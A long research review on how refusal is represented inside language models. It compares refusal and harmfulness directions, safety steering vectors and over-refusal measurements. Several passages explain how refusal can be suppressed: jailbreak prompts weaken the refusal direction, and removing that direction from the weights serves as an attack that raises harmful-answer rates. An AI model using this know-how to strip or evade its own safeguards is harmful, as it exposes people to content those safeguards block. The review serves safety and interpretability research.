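Zhao and colleagues computed a second difference in means at the last token of the request, which they call the harmfulness direction. Adding it to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse, as adding the refusal direction does. Yet the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to their conference slides.

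To find out whether the two vectors work in different ways, the researchers designed a task in which they should lead to different answers. The researchers described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes the request seem harmful should push the answer toward "Certainly", while one that only produces refusals should push it toward "No".

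| Request | Vector | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness, added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal, added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal, added | No |

The last row is the most informative because adding the refusal direction made the model deny that making a bomb could cause harm. If the direction represented danger, adding it could only have strengthened the opposite answer.

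That result also casts doubt on whether "refusal" is the right word. In a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. A vector for declining should have made the model decline. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, and that the vector may work shallowly, by directly bringing out words with a negative meaning. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

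If they are right, the refusal direction is less like the antonym vector than like the capital-city vector of Todd and colleagues, which may work partly by favoring the names of capitals. Gemma's reply about yoga doesn't settle the matter. A vector for the word "sorry" could not by itself supply the reason in that reply, which fits the request, but a model that has started a sentence with "I am unable to" will sensibly continue it with a reason.

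Prompts designed to get around refusal offer separate evidence that the refusal and harmfulness directions differ. Arditi and colleagues found that one such prompt strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They contrast this with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which the representation of harmfulness barely changed under similar prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that under some kinds of these prompts, the activations still grouped with harmful requests, but the refusal signal was weak. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

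The two directions could still be part of one causal chain. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of matched requests and the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request in a pair into the run on the other and measured how much the response changed. The copied part came from the "moral subspace", a set of three directions that separate moral from neutral texts. Copying a larger slice of this subspace had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but its effect on refusal was no larger than that of copying a single harm direction. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In this model, refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than on all the moral information the model represents. This result comes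 from one model and a small sample, and in Llama 3.1 8B refusal responded to moral content more broadly.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also separate a vector for recognizing harm from one for refusing. In three models, they added the refusal vector to 100 harmless prompts from each of two collections. None of the models had refused any of these prompts before the vector was added.

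| Model | Refused, Alpaca | Refused, Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 28% |

In Llama 3.1, the vector works almost like a switch for refusal, at least on Alpaca. The other two models still answered most harmless requests. The injection may have been too weak in those models, because Wu and colleagues adjust its strength while the model writes. Or these models may refuse only when they also represent the request as harmful, which Arditi and colleagues' vectors might cause because they mix harm with refusal. The refusal rates fit both explanations.

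### How many directions?

Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction that controls refusal in each model, and they found one. They describe the result as an existence proof, which doesn't rule out other such directions. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the other directions have different effects.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a refusal direction, much as Yang, Cho and colleagues did for task vectors. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model comply with harmful ones, with little change elsewhere. The learned vector induced refusal more effectively than the difference in means. On XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, it also led the model to refuse more harmful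 prompts at any given rate of refusing harmless ones.

They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A region of this kind, which they call a concept cone, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b vectors are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. The ban on negative values matters because subtracting a refusal vector would weaken refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. Vectors drawn at random from the cones induced refusal when added. The weakest vectors in a cone became much weaker as its dimension grew, though less so in larger models.

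Such a cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. Suppose an activation has four coordinates, and the later layers respond only to its dot product with w = (½, ½, ½, ½). Adding 1 to any one coordinate raises the dot product by ½. These four directions are perpendicular, and any mixture of them without negative weights also raises the dot product. An experimenter would therefore find a four-dimensional cone even though the later layers respond to only one quantity. The weakest vector would also get weaker as dimensions are added, because among n perpendicular vectors of length 1, at least one has at most 1/√n of the effect of w, which is 45% for n = 5.

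Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular vectors needn't be independent. They trained a refusal vector to be exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. For example, if a layer copies the first number of a vector into the second, it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but removing the first number before that layer also prevents the second from appearing. Harmfulness and refusal may be related in the same way, with one leading to the other despite a low cosine between them.

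Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard, although each new one had less effect than the last. Removing more of them together weakened refusal further, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. The researchers conclude that multiple mechanisms drive refusal.

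The conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence. Removing several parts of one weighted sum would also weaken refusal step by step. The search could hardly have found vectors with different effects, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them toward the same refusals, which they had generated with the difference-in-means vector. They list the shared targets as a limitation. Their directions clearly differ in angle and may differ in mechanism.

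### Different reasons to refuse

Starting from different kinds of refusal is more likely to reveal different effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 difference-in-means vectors, each from at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and an equal number that don't. Some kinds of refusal concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others involved requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

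In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest. Joad and colleagues take the values as a sign that the directions are distinct, and they are, but the numbers say little about how much the categories share. For all but one of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. That builds in some similarity. If a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, then a and b have nothing in common, yet

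cos(a − c, b − c) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

So a cosine of 0.5 could come from the shared subtraction alone.

Activations at these tokens may also vary along relatively few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four models, activations at the template token just before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, although the residual stream has thousands. In three of those models, unrelated directions could reach a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 by chance. Gemma was not among them, but cosines in this range should be interpreted with caution whenever they come from the template tokens.

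The behavioral results are clearer. Joad and colleagues added each vector to the model on a test set of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, balanced so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Every vector increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together until the model refused nearly everything. The increase was slightly more gradual with vectors from the non-safety categories. No vector made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Joad and colleagues compare all of them to a single control knob.

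The wording did change. Depending on the vector, the model cited a policy, asked for missing context or deflected the request more gently. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to a category or style. A possible explanation is that a vector from any category raises the shared core, which determines whether the model refuses, while the specific features affect how it refuses.

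Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar selectivity within Gemma 2 9B, where switching off the features aligned with one category's direction reduced refusal mainly in that category. The category directions are therefore nearly interchangeable for causing refusal but less so for preventing it. We would expect this if several triggers led to one response, because any trigger could still produce the response when another was disabled. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, fits this explanation.

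### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Prompts about hate speech and prompts about missing information differ in topic as well as in the reason to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* removes most of the difference in topic by using sets of four matched prompts. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" yields one request about a target that doesn't exist, which the model should decline because it can't know the answer, and one about a real, sensitive target, which it should decline for safety reasons. Each request has a control that changes only the target, so that the model can properly answer. In each of the 213 sets in the final collection, all six models refused both requests and answered both controls. Three were ordinary chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the other three were versions with extra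 training in both kinds of refusal.

At the last token of the prompt, the researchers computed two directions:

knowledge direction = mean of (unanswerable request − its control)

safety direction = mean of (unsafe request − its control)

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. The subtraction doesn't create this similarity, because each direction has its own controls, and the values are well above the chance levels that Reblitz-Richardson measured in other models. The comparison also helps separate refusal from harm. A question about a person who doesn't exist is hard to answer but seldom dangerous, so whatever the two directions share is more likely to be declining than harm.

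However, the overlap is lopsided. A simple classifier trained to tell unsafe requests from their controls was right 80 to 86% of the time on unanswerable requests and their controls. A classifier trained on unanswerable requests was right on only 58 to 63% of the safety cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One interpretation is that the first classifier relies mostly on the shared signal for declining, while the second relies more on signs of missing information, which don't help identify unsafe requests.

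Adding either direction generally made the models refuse control prompts that they would otherwise have answered. The effect was large for both directions in the retrained Llama model and smaller in the retrained Gemma. The researchers also added only the part of each direction that the other doesn't share. In a printed example, the part specific to knowledge led the model to explain its refusal by a lack of information, and the part specific to safety led it to cite safety concerns. One example is weak evidence, but results from the final layers are consistent with it. In those layers, the shared direction favors words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separates "legal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available.

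The two kinds of refusal are most similar between a quarter and halfway through the models' layers, and their separate signals become pronounced only near the final layers. The researchers infer that a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it. If so, a vector from the middle layers, where many of Arditi and colleagues' vectors come from, would mainly carry the decision to refuse, and the later layers would compute the reason from the request.

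## Vectors made from demonstrations of safe answers

The refusal direction is extracted from single requests, without any demonstrations. A more direct way to test whether refusal works like a task learned from examples is to extract a vector from examples of safe answers, as one would for antonyms, and inject it. Three overlapping teams of researchers, mostly based in Kharagpur and Singapore, have done this, one with a function vector and two with in-context vectors. Their vectors often made models' answers safer, but it is much less certain that they did so by making the models refuse.

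### A function vector from safe answers

In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) closely followed the method of Todd and colleagues. They wrote about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions paired with safe answers, followed by one more question. They extracted a function vector from these prompts and injected it at layer 9 with a coefficient of 0.5.

They tested the vector on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Their full system also uses guided decoding, which adjusts the probability of each next token using a second model they trained to give harmful answers.

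Guided decoding accounts for most of the system's success. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, it cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 49% to 5% by itself, and adding the vector only brought the rate down to 4%. On AdvBench, another general set, adding the vector to guided decoding raised the rate slightly, from 1.9% to 2.7%. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the vector alone, without guided decoding:

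| Test set | Llama 2 | With vector | Mistral | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 49.09 | 23.64 | 59.09 | 49.09 |
| AdvBench | 20.00 | 14.62 | 65.00 | 54.23 |
| DangerousQA | 12.50 | 4.00 | 69.50 | 66.50 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 | 19.92 | 52.12 | 46.60 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.00 | 45.57 | 72.42 | 70.42 |
| HarmEval | 21.63 | 14.55 | 35.09 | 46.35 |

DangerousQA consists of toxic questions. NicheHazardQA covers subjects such as hate speech and propaganda, and TechHazardQA covers technical ones such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. Banerjee and colleagues wrote HarmEval themselves, based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit.

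The 25-point drop on HEx-PHI is far too large to be chance. The five-point drop on AdvBench could be chance, since the test used only about 200 questions from that set. The small rise on TechHazardQA could be chance too. Mistral's 11-point rise on HarmEval is probably real. It is also the strangest result in the table, because the demonstrations came from HarmEval, and testing a vector on the source of its own examples should make it look better than it is.

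The benefit also largely disappeared when the model changed slightly. Banerjee and colleagues edited Llama 2 with ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a model's weights, because earlier work had found that such edits can weaken safeguards. In the edited model, the vector raised the attack success rate on four of the six sets, including from 24% to 35% on HEx-PHI. The edit alone had lowered the rate on HEx-PHI from 49% to 24%, about as much as the vector did in the original model. Nobody designed the edit to improve safety, so the similar improvement from the vector needn't mean that the vector carries a rule about safety.

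Another test used TechHazardQA questions disguised as programming tasks, with the opening "Write a function that performs" and a list of steps. The vector made almost no difference: Llama 2's rate went from 86.9% to 87.7% and Mistral's from 57.6% to 57.9%. When the prompt also asked for the code step by step, Mistral's rate rose from 41% to 49% with the vector. Both sample demonstrations that Banerjee and colleagues print begin with the same "Write a function" wording, so matching the format of the demonstrations to the format of the test was evidently not enough to make the vector work.

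These effects are much smaller than those of function vectors for ordinary tasks, and it is unclear why. The vector may capture the demonstrations poorly, or the demonstrations themselves may have little effect. For ordinary tasks, researchers compare the vector's effect with that of the demonstrations it came from. That comparison isn't possible here because Banerjee and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for prompts that include the ten safe answers.

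### Which heads and which examples

Todd and colleagues identified attention heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt and testing whether each head's usual output restored the right answer. Banerjee and colleagues used a ranking of this kind based on several general tasks, and did not rank heads by their effect on refusal.

In fact, the original procedure would fail for refusal. One of the sample answers is "I do not answer this because it is harmful." If every demonstrated answer is like that, each one fits every question, so shuffling them does no damage:

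P(refusal | shuffled prompt) ≈ P(refusal | intact prompt)

Every head would score close to zero, because no head can restore a probability that has not fallen. To rank heads for refusal, an experimenter would have to damage the prompt in another way, such as by replacing the refusals with harmful answers. Mixing in harmless requests with proper answers would also work, because shuffling the answers would then pair some refusals with harmless requests.

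Using the general heads makes the results hard to interpret. The drop on HEx-PHI could be early evidence that refusal relies on the same heads as tasks like giving antonyms or naming capital cities. But the vector is a sum of average outputs with nothing subtracted, so it also includes whatever those heads output for any list of questions and answers. A second vector, taken from the same heads while the model processes harmless questions with ordinary answers, would show how much of the effect comes from the list format. Banerjee and colleagues report no such comparison, and they did not test the refusal direction alongside their vector.

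All the questions in the demonstrations are harmful, so the examples are equally consistent with refusing everything and with refusing only harmful requests. Banerjee and colleagues measured over-refusal only for the full system, so it is unknown whether the vector alone made the models refuse harmless requests too. With the full system, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17.8% to 20.1% in Llama 2 and stayed at 5.2% in Mistral.

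They varied the vector's strength within the full system on Llama 2. Over-refusal was lowest at a coefficient of 0.5 and higher on either side. The attack success rate was the same below 0.5 as at 0.5, and slightly higher above it. These results don't fit a vector that simply pushes the model toward refusal, because adding more of it should then have increased over-refusal throughout and made harmful answers rarer. However, guided decoding may have hidden the vector's usual effect.

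Another problem is that the safety measure doesn't test for refusal. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer met ethical standards. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human judges more than 93% of the time, so the measure is reliable for what it covers. But an answer can meet ethical standards without being a refusal. In the second printed demonstration, the response to a question about stopping women from voting is that such actions are unethical, which isn't a refusal to answer. A vector that made the model moralize, or write something vague and harmless, would score as well as one that made it refuse.

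Some of the results by topic fit a change of tone. In Llama 2, the vector cut the rate from 25% to 10% for hate speech and from 29% to 14% for cruelty and violence, where a moral comment comes naturally. It raised the rate for two technical topics, from 52% to 61% for biotechnology and from 33% to 38% for banking and finance. But it cut the rate from 37% to 20% for questions about using advanced technology to create weapons, which are also technical, so tone can't be the whole explanation.

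### In-context vectors and the contrast between answers

Liu and colleagues first used the in-context vector for detoxification, a safety task in which a model has to rewrite a toxic sentence politely and keep its meaning. The vector reduced toxicity more than the usual method of placing examples in the prompt. A model that refused to rewrite the sentence would have failed the task by losing the meaning, so the vector worked by changing how the model expressed that meaning.

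In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) applied the method to harmful questions. They took about 30 questions from NicheHazardQA and paired each with a safe answer and a harmful one. From these pairs they computed an in-context vector using Liu and colleagues' method. They subtracted the last-token activations of the harmful text from those of the safe text, then took the first principal component of the differences. They injected this safety vector with a coefficient of 0.12.

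If the differences mostly point the same way, their first principal component is close to their average. For the earlier example, with differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0), both point along (1, 0). The safety vector is then nearly a difference in means, like the refusal direction, but it compares answers where the refusal direction compares requests. This table uses invented numbers for what the two texts might contain:

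| Text | Harmful request | Declines | Moral tone | Gives instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with safe answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same question with harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The harmfulness of the request cancels out, which it doesn't when harmful requests are contrasted with harmless ones. But the vector still mixes declining, moral tone and the absence of instructions, along with any consistent difference in length or formatting. The activations also come from the end of a finished answer, whereas Arditi and colleagues took theirs just before the answer starts, when the model is about to refuse or comply. It is therefore unclear whether this vector would make a model begin a safe answer.

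Hazra and colleagues also combined their vector with a change to the model's weights, which subtracts what the model learns when they train it on harmful answers. Their results for the vector alone cover two chat models and three models that other developers had trained further for mathematics or programming. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after adding the vector:

| Test set | Llama 2 | Mistral | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
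|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.81 → 14.62 | 60.96 → 44.23 | 79.62 → 79.62 | 56.73 → 49.81 | 92.19 → 88.08 |
| DangerousQA | 8.50 → 8.00 | 59.00 → 40.00 | 76.50 → 79.00 | 27.00 → 8.50 | 82.00 → 79.50 |
| HarmfulQA | 23.99 → 20.01 | 49.73 → 45.66 | 63.03 → 68.26 | 42.21 → 36.82 | 65.97 → 61.33 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 → 25.14 | 41.09 → 39.90 | 62.30 → 64.29 | 46.47 → 44.72 | 66.23 → 64.38 |
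| HEx-PHI | 42.42 → 23.94 | 54.55 → 47.58 | 77.27 → 75.15 | 64.24 → 46.36 | 81.21 → 78.79 |

The rate fell in 21 of the 25 cases, a more consistent result than the function vector's. It also fell on all five sets in a version of Llama 2 edited with harmless facts. A vector made from examples of safe answers can therefore make several models safer without retraining, at least on these tests.

Many of the changes are too small to be convincing, though. The two teams share several members and tested the same version of Mistral, but they measured starting rates of 69.5% and 59% on DangerousQA, and 52% and 41% on NicheHazardQA. Different samples of questions and different instructions to the GPT-4 judge may explain the gap. If such choices can change a rate by ten points, a change of two or three points after adding a vector is weak evidence that the vector had an effect.

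NicheHazardQA supplied the 30 questions and was also a test set, but this overlap doesn't explain the gains. Mistral improved by only about one point on NicheHazardQA, compared with 19 on DangerousQA. Taking the examples from another collection also changed the full system's rate on AdvBench only slightly, from 6.2% to 7.1%.

The vector helped least in WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, which gave unsafe answers most often to begin with. It may strengthen safeguards that a model already has but be unable to supply missing ones. This would fit the idea that a function vector triggers a procedure but doesn't carry it out. But Mistral also started with a high rate of unsafe answers and still improved by 17 points on AdvBench. Hazra and colleagues used the same coefficient throughout, without searching for the best value, so the vector may have been too weak for some models.

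Over-refusal rates are again reported only for the full system. On XSTest, Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 17.8% to 8.7%, while Mistral's rose from 5.2% to 5.7%. Llama 2 also gave fewer unsafe answers. If that safety gain came from a general push toward refusal, we would expect Llama 2 to refuse more harmless prompts, though the change to the weights could have offset such a push.

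Hazra and colleagues used the refusal direction only as an attack, following Arditi and colleagues in altering Llama 2 to remove it. On DangerousQA, the attack success rate rose only from 8.5% to 10.5%. Either the attack mostly failed, or most of Llama 2's answers to these questions are harmless even when it doesn't refuse. If the second explanation is right, a low attack success rate on this set is poor evidence that the model is refusing.

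They also combined the attack with their own change to the weights, then added the safety vector. The rate fell from 12.5% to 8% on DangerousQA, a drop of only about nine answers, and from 22% to 19.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The vector might therefore make answers safer without using the refusal direction. But it might also contain some of that direction and add it back, since the attack only keeps the model's own layers from writing along it.

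### Safer answers without refusal

*SAFEMATH* (2026) provides the clearest case of a safety vector that produces something other than refusal. Basu, Mitra and colleagues rewrote about 1,900 school math problems so that the stories became harmful but the sums stayed the same. In one, Rachel steals $200 from a neighbor and spends a quarter of it on lunch and half on drugs, and the model has to work out how much is left. A good response solves the problem without repeating the harmful language, so a refusal would count as a failure.

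They built their safety vector by the same method as Hazra and colleagues, from TechHazardQA questions with harmful and safe answers. None of these examples shows how to solve a problem politely. Even so, adding the vector alone did not lower accuracy in any of the five models:

| Model | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with safety vector |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath 8B | 84.90% | 88.02% |
| LlamaMath 70B | 84.48% | 91.84% |
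| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.93% | 87.86% |
| Qwen2Math 7B | 78.18% | 78.80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.66% | 77.71% |

Qwen3's gain amounts to one more problem solved. The other small gains may be partly due to the researchers trying several coefficients and keeping one that worked well. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse, which it would have if the vector had made the models refuse.

The answers did become safer overall. An automatic scorer gave LlamaMath 8B and DeepSeekMath lower harm scores in most categories when they used only the safety vector. In the Rachel problem, the model with the vector wrote that she spent $100 on "medicines", left out the drug dealer, and correctly found that $50 remained. Basu and colleagues also had six students judge 200 of LlamaMath 8B's answers, and the share they marked safe rose from 40.5% to 50%. That comparison also used a second vector for mathematical correctness,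 so the rise can't be attributed to the safety vector alone. Some answers still contained words such as "bombs" and "explosives".

A contrast between safe and harmful answers can therefore change a model's wording without stopping it from answering. This doesn't prove that Hazra and colleagues' vector did the same in Llama 2. The two LlamaMath models were made by training base models on mathematics, so they may have little refusal behavior for a vector to trigger. The same vector might cause refusals in a chat model but only milder language in the LlamaMath models. The coefficients were also often tiny, as low as 0.01 in three of the five models.

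Basu and colleagues compared their method with an in-context vector made with Hazra and colleagues' published code. The vector cut accuracy from 85% to 64% in LlamaMath 8B, from 87% to 51% in DeepSeekMath and from 78% to 32% in Qwen3. The models may have started refusing, or the vector may have disrupted their arithmetic. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. Counting unsafe answers has a similar limitation, because the count can fall whether a model refuses or changes its tone.

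### Separating refusal from tone

One remedy is to choose examples that differ in less. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes a refusal vector from harmful prompts only, using the difference in means at the last token of the chat template:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts the model refuses − mean of h over harmful prompts it answers

Because both sets are harmful, most of the signal for harm should cancel. Some may remain, since models probably refuse the most blatant requests more often. The method also uses one instruction to produce refusals of a single short sentence with no reasons, and another to produce refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative.

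The same distinction would be useful in demonstrations. An experimenter could make one vector from flat refusals, another from refusals with a moral explanation, and a third from harmless requests answered in a moralizing tone. If only the first two made a model decline, the effect would come from the refusals in the demonstrations. If all three lowered the attack success rate equally, tone would be the better explanation. The experiment would have to count refusals separately from safe answers, and also count refusals of harmless requests.

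Another approach is to keep the vector and remove the part of it that lies along the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the remainder of a safety vector v is

v′ = v − (v · r)r

If v = (3, 4) and the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), removing the component of v along r leaves v′ = (0, 4). If v′ improved safety less than v does, at least part of v's effect would come from refusal. If v′ improved safety just as much, tone or format would become a more likely explanation, but not a certain one, because a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction can still lead to refusal in later layers.

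## How the two kinds of vector compare

Banerjee and colleagues made a function vector from safe answers but did not compare it with the refusal direction. Such a comparison would need careful interpretation because the two methods keep and discard different things, so the vectors could have the same effect on refusal and still point in quite different directions.

### What each method keeps

An activation is the sum of everything that earlier components have added to it, so we can write both vectors as sums over components:

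refusal direction = sum over all components up to layer ℓ of (mean output on harmful requests − mean output on harmless requests)

function vector = sum over the chosen heads of their mean output on prompts with demonstrations

The first sum includes every attention head and every small network up to the layer where the experimenter takes the vector. The second includes only a few heads, from any layer, and subtracts nothing. The same two choices separate the other kinds of vector:

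| | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All components | Task vector | Refusal direction, in-context vector |
| Selected heads | Function vector | Heads' deviations from their usual output |

The subtraction leaves mostly perceived harm and the coming refusal, and researchers disagree about what to call the result. *RAS* (2026), a method for scoring a model's safety from its activations, keeps the name "refusal direction" but does not assume that the direction isolates refusal from the recognition of harm. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) treats the same contrast as a measure of harm recognition. To capture refusal, it contrasts a fixed refusal with a compliant answer to the same prompt.

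A function vector includes both the chosen heads' usual output and what they add for the task. The usual output can encode the prompt's format, the typical answer length and the tone, so function vectors from the same heads resemble one another to some degree whatever the task.

### How much an angle can show

Suppose activations had only three axes: how harmful a request seems, how strongly the model leans toward declining, and how much the prompt looks like a list of questions and answers. Invented values for the two vectors might be:

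refusal direction r = (2, 1, 0)

function vector f = (0, 1, 2)

Both have the same refusal component, 1. If the later layers used only that number to decide whether to refuse, either vector would have the same effect. Yet the cosine similarity is low:

cos(r, f) = (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) / (√5 × √5) = 1/5 = 0.2

A high similarity can also mislead. Ordinary questions with ordinary answers might give the function vector c = (0, 0, 2), which has no refusal component but still has a cosine of 0.89 with f. A vector for harm alone, (2, 0, 0), has the same cosine with r.

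Subtracting on both sides makes the comparison fairer. The difference f − c is (0, 1, 0), with the format gone. On the other side, *ALTSTEER* contrasts harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, which would ideally also give (0, 1, 0). The cosines then change a great deal:

| | f | f − c |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| r with harm canceled | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The refusal component is 1 in all four vectors. Only the unrelated content has changed.

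Real activations are more complicated than this example. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse by adding a harmfulness direction, so the later layers don't ignore the harm axis. But the example still shows that a cosine of 0.2 between a demonstration vector and the refusal direction would not mean that the two have different effects.

Such a result also wouldn't be due to chance by the usual standard, which is comparison with random vectors. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared refusal directions with random vectors in a Llama and a Qwen model, and every cosine had an absolute value below 0.05. A vector for a persona that works against refusal had cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal direction. But random vectors are a weak baseline, because real activations vary along relatively few dimensions. A better baseline would be the function vector for an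 unrelated task, made from the same attention heads.

Some evidence suggests that a vector's alignment with the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how the attack success rate changed with a vector's strength. The slope of this relationship was smaller for vectors that aligned more closely with the refusal direction, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96. This supports measuring how far a vector points toward refusal, whatever else it contains. It can't show whether the useful part is refusal or harm, because the refusal direction contains both.

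### The decision and the rule

The antonym vector makes a model perform an operation whose result depends on the input word. Adding the refusal direction can make a model decline a request whether it is for a cake recipe or a bomb. The refusal direction therefore seems to carry the decision to decline rather than the rule "if the request is harmful, decline".

A simple model makes the difference measurable. Let harm be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose that

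log odds of refusing = b + w × harm

Here b is the general tendency to refuse and w is how much harm matters. A vector that carries the decision raises b. A vector that carries or triggers the rule raises w. Take a poorly protected model with b = −3 and w = 3, and add 3 to one or the other:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 50% | 5% |
| Decision vector, b + 3 | 95% | 50% |
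| Rule vector, w + 3 | 95% | 5% |

The two vectors are much harder to tell apart in a model that already separates harmful requests from harmless ones well. With b = −6 and w = 6, adding 3 to b raises refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 95%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 0.2% to 5%. The vector adds 3 to the log odds of refusal for both kinds of request, but its effect looks like a conditional rule because the model already separated them. Experimenters should therefore compare changes in log odds as well as in percentages.

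Joad and colleagues' 200 test prompts largely avoid this problem, because the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. An equal push should therefore raise both refusal rates equally, and the two rates did rise together. In terms of the simple model, their vectors raised b and left w roughly unchanged. Wu and colleagues similarly argue, based on their injections into harmless prompts, that carrying out a refusal depends on how strongly the refusal vector is active and doesn't strictly require harmful content.

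Arditi and colleagues accepted only vectors that made a model refuse harmless requests. A rule vector, which would raise w alone, would have failed that test, and this limits what their result shows. The problem applies less to Joad and colleagues, who looked for a strength at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts while refusals of harmless ones stayed under a limit. Although their search favored selective vectors, the two refusal rates still rose together, including with vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features.

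But all of these vectors came from contrasting prompts, so another method may produce a rule vector. A single fixed vector can trigger a rule that depends on the input, as the learned vector for judging movie reviews did.

A rule written in the prompt can have a different effect on each request. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, study what a safety instruction adds to the activation at the last token of a query q:

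δ(q) = activation with the instruction − activation without it

The query affects both activations, so δ can be large for a harmful request and small for a harmless one. Injecting the same vector for every query removes that variation. If δ were (0, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, the average of the two would be (0, ½), which is too weak for harmful requests and unwanted for harmless ones.

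A written safety rule may be less conditional in practice than its wording suggests. Dherin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B an instruction to be helpful and to "strictly refuse" dangerous, toxic or unethical requests. The attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 13.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 19.6%. If we count every failed attack as a refusal, the log odds of refusing rose by about 0.8 for harmful requests and 0.6 for harmless ones. Most of the effect was a general increase in refusals, even though the instruction specified which requests to refuse.

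This result comes from one small model, and the harmless test requests are counterparts of the harmful ones. Still, it means that if a vector from demonstrations of refusal mostly raised b, that alone wouldn't distinguish it from other ways of putting the rule in a prompt. Dherin and colleagues optimized the instruction, or text added to it, to have more effect on harmful queries and less on harmless ones, and some of the optimized versions improved both rates.

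### The heads that write a task

If refusal works like a task learned from demonstrations, the two might share attention heads. Function vectors depend on a small set of heads that have a large effect on the task, but not every behavior seems to have such a set.

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested function vectors and in-context vectors on the same six tasks in Llama 2 7B Chat. Function vectors did better on the four tasks with exact answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalizing a word. In-context vectors did better on the two that required a change of tone: rewriting a toxic sentence politely, and following a negative sentence with a positive continuation. On the positive continuations, the function vector shifted the model's output in the wrong direction.

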